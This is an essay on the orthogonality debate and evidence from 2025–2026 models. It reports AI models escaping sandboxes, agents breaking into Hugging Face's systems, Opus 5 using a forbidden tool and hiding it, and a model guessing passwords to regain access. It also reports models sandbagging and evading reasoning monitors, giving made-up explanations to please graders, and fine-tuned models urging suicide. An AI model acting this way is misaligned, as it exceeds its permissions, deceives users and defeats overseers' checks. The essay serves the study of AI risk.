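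Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a goal in the sense the counting argument requires. They think a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and people describe its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. On this view, developers have to produce the right behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet, but don't also have to control a hidden goal inside it.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This seems much too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming won't happen. The paper also offers some evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could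 escape. This evidence is suggestive, but too weak to support such a low estimate.

### Can the counting argument be repaired?

Defenders mostly reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible sets of numbers inside a neural network instead of the rules it could learn. Many different sets can produce the same behaviour, and simple rules, such as addition, correspond to far more sets than complicated rules do. If we count sets, we should expect networks to learn addition, as they do.

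This defends counting in general, but the question becomes whether kindness is simple in the relevant sense. Byrnes argues in the discussion beneath the essay that it isn't. In the arithmetic example, addition is the simplest rule that fits the training problems. But a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so every goal fits the training data equally well. If training favours the simplest goal that fits, it could favour something like making everything black, which is much simpler than human welfare.

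Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide "negligible evidence" of doom if we have other reasons to think that an AI won't scheme. His reply also seems to assume that the AI can already scheme when it acquires its goals. But an AI probably learns much of what it cares about while it is still too weak to deceive anyone. It might then protect those goals as it becomes more capable, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

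A commenter describes a small experiment that favours the optimists. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. The first premise predicts this sort of mistake. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, even though many strange goals would still have fitted the training. The fix worked because the researchers knew what had gone wrong, and they might not know that with a superintelligence.

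Another defender, in the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, says that only a tiny share of possible minds are kind, on almost any reasonable way of describing the possibilities. The essay's author calls this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and offers a comparison from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would produce one with legs, yet natural selection has produced many intelligent animals with legs. Nobody knows whether it is equally easy to select for an AI that "doesn't kill us".

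The defender gives illustrative numbers, which he admits are the first that came to mind. He puts the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999. Starting from a network trained on human writing raises that to about 20%, and further training raises it to perhaps 50%. On these numbers, counting has almost no influence on the final answer, and he says that nearly all the work is in figuring out what training does.

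The counting argument shows that we need some reason to expect good goals, since they won't appear by luck. The 2026 essay grants that the argument is some evidence. But the argument cannot show that no such reason exists.

### The case that good behaviour comes easily

Optimists think there are two such reasons. Developers select for good behaviour, and language models learn about human values from human writing.

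Partly for commercial reasons, companies discard systems that insult customers or ignore instructions, and train the next version to do better. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses the example of an AI that wants to spend all its time building anime cat-girls. Such an AI is possible, but given what we know about the economy and the culture inside AI companies, it is very unlikely that anyone would train one.

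The second reason predates the wide use of chatbots. In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* what would happen if developers simply kept adding data and computing power. He thought a powerful system might learn human values just from making sense of its data, and he estimated about a 10% chance that this would lead to aligned AI.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is much more optimistic. In late 2025 he argued that models learn what is good and bad during pretraining, and that a little further training then makes them good. He describes good behaviour as a basin, meaning that a model that starts nearby tends to move towards it. If he is right, each model could help developers supervise and train its successor, which would start in the basin too.

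He considers the objection that present models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that if so, their written reasoning should show plans to take over, because they are also too weak to hide them. He reports seeing no such plans and asks why they would suddenly appear. This reply depends on what researchers have observed so far, and it gets weaker as models get better at concealment.

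Selection also favours whatever looks good to the people or programs doing the selecting. One of Garriga-Alonso's readers complains that a model invented quotations from a document it could not read, and that they looked exactly like what he had asked for. Others in the discussion call this an honest malfunction. Either way, if graders can't tell real quotations from convincing fakes, training will reward both.

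Garriga-Alonso says he isn't fully convinced of his own thesis. He wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment", and expects present tools to be enough. So he is claiming that making AI safe is fairly easy, though it still takes effort.

### Hubinger's reply to the optimists

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that present models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he compares trusting what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and a median human would each want after ideal reflection. He thinks it would be a close choice and that he would probably choose Claude. He is still very worried, because he thinks developers have not yet met the hard parts of alignment.

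One difficulty is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. People can read what current models do, judge whether it is acceptable, correct any faults they find, and check again. This stops working when a model's actions are too complicated for anyone to understand. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

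The other hard part is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they keep behaving well when nobody can check. Hubinger describes three ways this could fail, and in early 2024 he estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic.

| Source of bad goals | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
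| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character that the model learned from its training text | 10–15% | Developers have met only cases that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely encountered |

The last of these resembles Byrnes's argument. Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a business for years. Training an AI to do that rewards it for gathering money and influence, and favours systems that pursue the same goal over a long time. Hubinger thinks most such systems would pretend to be aligned so that nobody changed their goals. Once a system pretends, its behaviour in training no longer depends on its goals, so training stops correcting them and they could drift in any direction.

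Each step is plausible, but Hubinger's estimates are too low to support the default-danger claim. Even if no two of these failures could happen together, his 2024 figures would put the chance of at least one between 35% and 50%. He has since lowered the first estimate, which brings the range down to between 31% and 45%. The figures leave out failures of supervision, which would raise the total. A person can consider alignment hard and unsolved, or think that chances well below half are unacceptable, without thinking that harmful goals are more likely than not. David Dalrymple, another researcher Transformer interviewed, finds models more aligned than he had expected, but he still puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 5% or more.

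### Barak's middle view

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with the optimists that developers can improve safety by working on it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he treats safety as one more capability, which will get better as companies spend more on it. He also expects people to be willing to pay for greater safety as they use AI for more important work. But he denies that safety will improve quickly enough on its own.

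Like Decker, Barak compares AI to aviation, but he draws a more cautious lesson. About one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident. Reaching that level took decades, even though everyone involved wanted to prevent crashes. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. At that rate, they would fall by only about 60% in ten years. Barak thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships within a decade. It is also harder to measure whether an AI is safe than whether a plane has landed.

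He also doesn't expect an automated AI researcher to solve the problem just before it becomes urgent. He thinks companies will already be using powerful AI throughout the economy by the time such a researcher exists. Even good solutions take time to spread. Cryptographers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine, had weaknesses, but many systems were still using it in 2020. He therefore wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety all along.

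Barak also challenges the assumption that a safe AI has to be kind. He wants AI to follow detailed rules reliably and to interpret unclear ones as an ordinary reasonable person would. If he is right, such an AI could be harmless without being kind, and the third premise matters less. But Byrnes's worry applies to obedience too, since a ruthless system that developers reward for following the rules might learn only to avoid getting caught breaking them. Barak says that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such obedience.

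He adds that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals. This doesn't affect how likely such goals are, but it means that predicting extinction requires premises beyond the default-danger claim, which is about goals.

### Where the sides part

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), Byrnes puts Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and almost everyone who works on or studies language models on the other. Many on the second side also fear that AI will scheme, but they expect this to result from competition between companies, careless programmers or malicious people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it because nobody knows how to avoid it. Byrnes sees merit in both positions, but he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence.

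The two sides disagree more about whether an AI can go far beyond human knowledge while still relying on what it learned by imitating people than they do about present models. Byrnes doubts that it can. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. To do the same, the models would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection has to depend on which ideas achieve results, because otherwise errors would pile up. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from us would matter less and less.

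A reader replies that humans also choose between ideas by their results, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might learn to work the same way, including the concern for others. Byrnes doubts this, because he thinks a model could imitate someone who has just spent a month learning a new branch of mathematics, but couldn't imitate the learning process well enough to learn a completely different subject.

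Even if models can go beyond human knowledge, it is unclear whether their good behaviour would survive the training needed to get them there. Optimists expect an AI that begins by imitating people to keep roughly human aims as it becomes better at achieving them. Byrnes and Hubinger expect heavy training on long tasks to replace those aims with whatever aims succeed at those tasks. This question is becoming less hypothetical, because developers already use reinforcement learning on language models and, as the same reader points out, its share of their training is growing.

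The sides also disagree about how much to trust evidence from systems that people can still check. Garriga-Alonso sees a run of well-behaved models as a good reason to expect the next one to behave well. Hubinger thinks such a run shows little about models that are too capable to check. He proposes that researchers deliberately create the long-task problem in models before companies run into it by accident. Researchers would understand the faults in these models because they had put them there.

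## What does the behaviour of present systems show?

Present AI models mostly behave well, but developers have worked hard to make them do so, so the models' behaviour is poor evidence of what would happen without that work. Experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained badly are more informative about the orthogonality thesis, and they support its weak form.

### What can a well-trained model show?

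According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, after pretraining the company trained the model to follow the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment work ranging from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. So if these models are honest and polite, we can't tell how much of that comes from their intelligence.

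Comparing weaker models with stronger ones does not show whether greater capability itself makes AI safer, because companies have improved their safety methods and their models at the same time.

Developers also keep some versions of their models with little safety training, and these allow a better comparison. Anthropic asked such versions of Opus 5 and the less capable Sonnet 5 to run two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and one to inflame divisions within a country. At the hardest level, Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32, while Sonnet 5 had 18.5 and 22. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

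The refusals therefore came from training. Without that training, the more capable model was better at the harmful task. But these versions were doing what someone had asked, so the test doesn't show that they would harm anyone on their own initiative.

### Training a model on insecure code

In 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a narrow set of examples that answered programming requests with code that had security flaws. According to a reader of Aaronson's *The Evil Vector*, the main results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model built for programming.

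The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, they also praised Hitler, urged users to kill themselves and argued that AIs should rule the world. The researchers asked AI experts how surprising various results would be, without revealing which one they had found. The experts said this one would be extremely surprising.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which researchers fine-tuned models on the same flawed code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The effect seems to depend partly on what the code implies about its author, since someone who slips insecure code to an unsuspecting customer is betraying that customer, while someone who writes it for a class is helping the students.

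This supports the weak form, because a little training turned a generally helpful model towards conduct that almost everyone would call evil, and the model's intelligence did not prevent the change. The experiment also extends the evidence beyond humans, though not very far, since the models learned what villains say from human writing.

The experiment is not proof, for two reasons. A model that praises Hitler in a chat may not have a harmful final goal, and Aaronson suspects that such models have learned only to play good and evil characters. The models are also far from superintelligent, so someone who thinks that intelligence guarantees good goals only above some very high level could accept every result of the experiment.

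### Why did some people see good news?

Aaronson called the result the most surprising and important discovery so far in AI alignment, and he found it partly reassuring. He took it as evidence that something like telling an intelligent AI to be good, and trusting it to work out what we mean, does work on present models. Newcomers had suggested this for years, and alignment researchers had explained why it would fail. Training a model to act well or badly in one area seems to push its behaviour the same way in others, as if the network contained a single slider between good and evil.

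According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky called this "possibly" the best alignment news he had heard all year, then explained why he still expected everyone to die on our present course.

Their reaction makes sense if the main worry is that training cannot set an AI's goals precisely. Developers can test a model in only a small share of the situations it will meet. If its good qualities tend to come together, training it to behave well in those situations may improve its behaviour in the rest. If its honesty, kindness and respect for the law were unrelated, developers would have to train each one separately.

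The same link makes mistakes more dangerous, because a company that accidentally rewarded its model for one kind of cheating might get a model that is worse in many other ways. Aaronson recognises this, and says finding the slider is only a first step, because developers also need a reliable way to keep it on the good side.

He also denies that the result is evidence for moral realism. The models are presumably learning what people generally regard as good and evil, and a superintelligence might apply those ideas disastrously in a situation unlike anything in its training text.

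The result is about how a model's values relate to each other, not how they relate to its intelligence. Two equally capable models could both have tightly connected values, with one model's values good and the other's bad. So the experiment gives some support to Aaronson's view that models learn about the world and about morality together, but it does not show that they will act on what they learn about morality.

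### Explanations and replications

Later researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when fine-tuning can change the network only in a very limited way. Researchers disagree about why it happens and how stable it is.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives an explanation close to Aaronson's slider. While a network processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers found a few directions in this space that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common and that existed before any fine-tuning.

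The researchers tested whether the directions cause broad misalignment. When they removed the directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned, stronger additions produced more misalignment, up to 45.4%. Blocking the directions in the updates that training makes to the network, instead of in its activity, still left the rate at 26.6%. The researchers also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it.

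One of Aaronson's readers wondered whether fine-tuning merely reverses the safety training that developers add at the end, which might be shallow and easy to undo. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report some evidence against this. They recorded the internal activity that test questions produced in models before the narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions worked even for models that had only been pretrained, so at least part of the pattern seems to exist before any safety training.

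Zhang and colleagues also found that the misalignment affects some questions much more than others. If that is right, treating misalignment as a single scale is too simple. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned in general. They did not find a strong example.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. The researchers also made models misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, but found that the results depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A small number of good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models between misalignment and good behaviour. They also found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment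 has a stable signature inside the network, which is hard to reconcile with the persona explanation.

The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research showing that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured effect, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A damaged model may give terrible answers because it has become worse at everything. To separate the two, the paper proposes a benchmark that covers eight kinds of bad behaviour, reports capability alongside them, and pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one.

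These doubts matter more for the hope that good conduct in one area will spread to all the others than for the weak form of the thesis. That hope requires a strong and stable link between areas, which researchers have not yet established. The weak form requires only that some capable models have bad aims, and even a brittle effect can produce such models.

### Do newer and more capable models behave better?

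Newer models generally score better on their developers' alignment tests, but the trend is uneven and doesn't follow capability very closely.

Anthropic's main test is an automated audit. One AI model plays users and sets up situations, the model under study responds, and a third model scores its behaviour on several dozen measures. The audit of Opus 5 used about 1,600 scenarios in about 3,200 sessions, including requests for help with crimes and chances to undermine Anthropic's safety work. Opus 5 did better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, although it ignored explicit restrictions slightly more often than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the next Opus model has the best scores of any model so far.

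Several comparisons within the Claude family help to separate capability from other causes:

- Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 behaved better than the older Sonnet 4.6 but worse than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. Here greater capability goes with better conduct.
- Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found about the same low level of misaligned behaviour in both.
- Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 and was not more capable overall, yet it behaved better.
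- Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported a similar overall rate of misaligned behaviour, with some increases.

Mythos 5 did not behave better than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5. We would not expect this pattern if intelligence itself produced good conduct. A better explanation is that Anthropic's safety methods improved between releases, though the company doesn't publish enough about its training to confirm this.

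Figures in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) support the same conclusion. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where an AI can work without affecting anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. It counted how often each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

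| Model | Release | Tasks in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 3.1% |

In about five months, the number of escapes fell from roughly 700 to fewer than 60 for every 1,800 tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model and Mythos 5.1 are about equally capable on many tests, and they came out three weeks apart. But Mythos 5.1 escaped more than six times as often. At least in this respect, models of similar ability can behave very differently.

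When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on programming and computer tasks without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement. It simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within what users had authorised.

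A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if it is more capable. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that attempts fewer attacks can still complete more of them if it is much better at hacking. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of an earlier system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by 50%.

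### How far can we trust the tests?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals linked to awareness of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. This suggests that recognising tests did improve that model's behaviour, but only slightly.

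Models' suspicion that they are being tested may have grown since. Opus 5 voiced such suspicion less often than the models before it, for reasons Anthropic could not identify. But when Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found cases in which Opus 5 seemed to take a grader into account without mentioning it. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mythos 5.2's low escape rate could therefore be partly because it behaved better when it suspected a test.

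Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over this text than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors detecting it.

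OpenAI stresses that Astra mostly did these things when told to, and that it found no sign of secret messages in Astra's written reasoning. But if a model can hide its faults, seeing fewer of them is weaker evidence that it behaves well. Transformer reports that OpenAI thinks it probably wouldn't catch Astra covertly underperforming. Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety work it disliked.

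Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that sell the models. In Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, other Claude models ran the sessions and scored the results, so they may share blind spots with the model they were judging. Outside testers have often studied something other than alignment. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before release but concentrated on whether it could speed up AI research, and did not try to assess its alignment.

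### When test agents attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

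Less dramatic violations occurred in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At that rate, a million outputs could still include nearly 100 attempts. When a test accidentally logged an early version of the model out of a service, the model tried common passwords and eventually found another way in.

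In another case, Opus 5 opened a web page with a tool that its instructions had forbidden. It noted the rule in its written reasoning, then persuaded itself that the rule did not apply. It did not tell the user what it had done.

### Overzealous or harmful?

Anthropic says that the violations it found in Opus 5 served the user's task rather than an independent goal. The company's monitoring found no openly malicious acts and no long-term plans to deceive or escape oversight. On this account, the model was overzealous in pursuing the task and gave too little weight to the rules.

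A model that does harm only to finish a task would be better than one with a hidden wish to harm people, because it would stop once it had finished the task or had an easier way of doing it. But it can still be dangerous, just as the paperclip maximiser kills people without wishing them harm. An agent that breaks into a company's computers because the break-in helps with a test is using harm as a means, which instrumental convergence would lead us to expect from agents with many different goals. It also doesn't care enough about other people's property to keep it from breaking in.

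These cases are some evidence that the models give weight to rules, since the models follow them nearly all the time and sometimes look for excuses when they don't. In some situations, though, they seem to give more weight to succeeding at the task.

It is also unclear whether the models were pursuing "the user's task". Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity from when it opened the forbidden web page, using a tool that translates such activity into words. The output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its action, although it was not in training and no grader was involved. The output also contained the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". When Anthropic reviewed the model's training, it found some cases in which Opus 5 tried to satisfy its guess at the grading criteria instead of doing the task.

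A model that was scored during much of its training might have developed an unintended final goal of getting high scores, or the approval of an imagined grader. It would then look helpful and overzealous in ordinary work, because helpfulness usually scores well. The same goal could be dangerous in a much more powerful system. The evidence for such a goal is weak, since the translation tool may be unreliable and a few cases prove little, but we should not assume that overzealous behaviour comes from a harmless goal.

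### What follows for each claim?

Emergent misalignment adds an artificial example to the human ones that support the weak form. Present systems count most strongly against the claim that AI is safe however people build it, because people have now built capable models that encourage suicide and others that run influence campaigns on request.

The good conduct of Claude and Astra is weak evidence against the strong form. If high intelligence excluded benevolence, we might expect good conduct to become harder to produce as models improved, but so far companies have mostly managed to produce more of it. However, a model can behave well without being benevolent, and present models may not be intelligent enough to test a claim about superintelligence.

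The claim that ordinary commercial training is enough is the hardest to test, because no leading company has released a model with the commercial training and none of the safety work. Some faults in released models look like products of ordinary incentives. Anthropic used automated tools to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and the clearest problem was confident answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. In one visual puzzle, the model chose answer B in its private reasoning because such puzzles often have that answer, then told the user it had checked how the diagonals met when the shape was folded.

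Customers want correct answers without false explanations, but a training program that checks only the answer will reward a lucky guess with a made-up explanation. Commercial training can therefore teach a model to mislead people even if everyone involved wants an honest product. A made-up explanation of a puzzle does little damage, but it would matter more if people relied on such a model to explain whether a bridge or a drug was safe.

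The claim that AI is safe given present safety work has the most support. It seems roughly true of the leading models in everyday use, and companies have corrected some serious faults quickly, as the fall in sandbox escapes shows. But OpenAI had done a great deal of safety work before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and afterwards it had to stop training and do more. The work that was enough for one model was therefore not enough for the next.

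Correction also depends on noticing the fault. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" in July 2026 and as "low" in September. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins the case that misalignment risk is low with the claim that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The report lists among its limitations that this claim may be wrong and that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert abilities than earlier models, which weakens parts of the argument. Anthropic replies that it had more support for its conclusions than it needed. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but he worries that a company that assesses each model only against the last one could keep accepting small changes after the original argument has stopped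 being believable.
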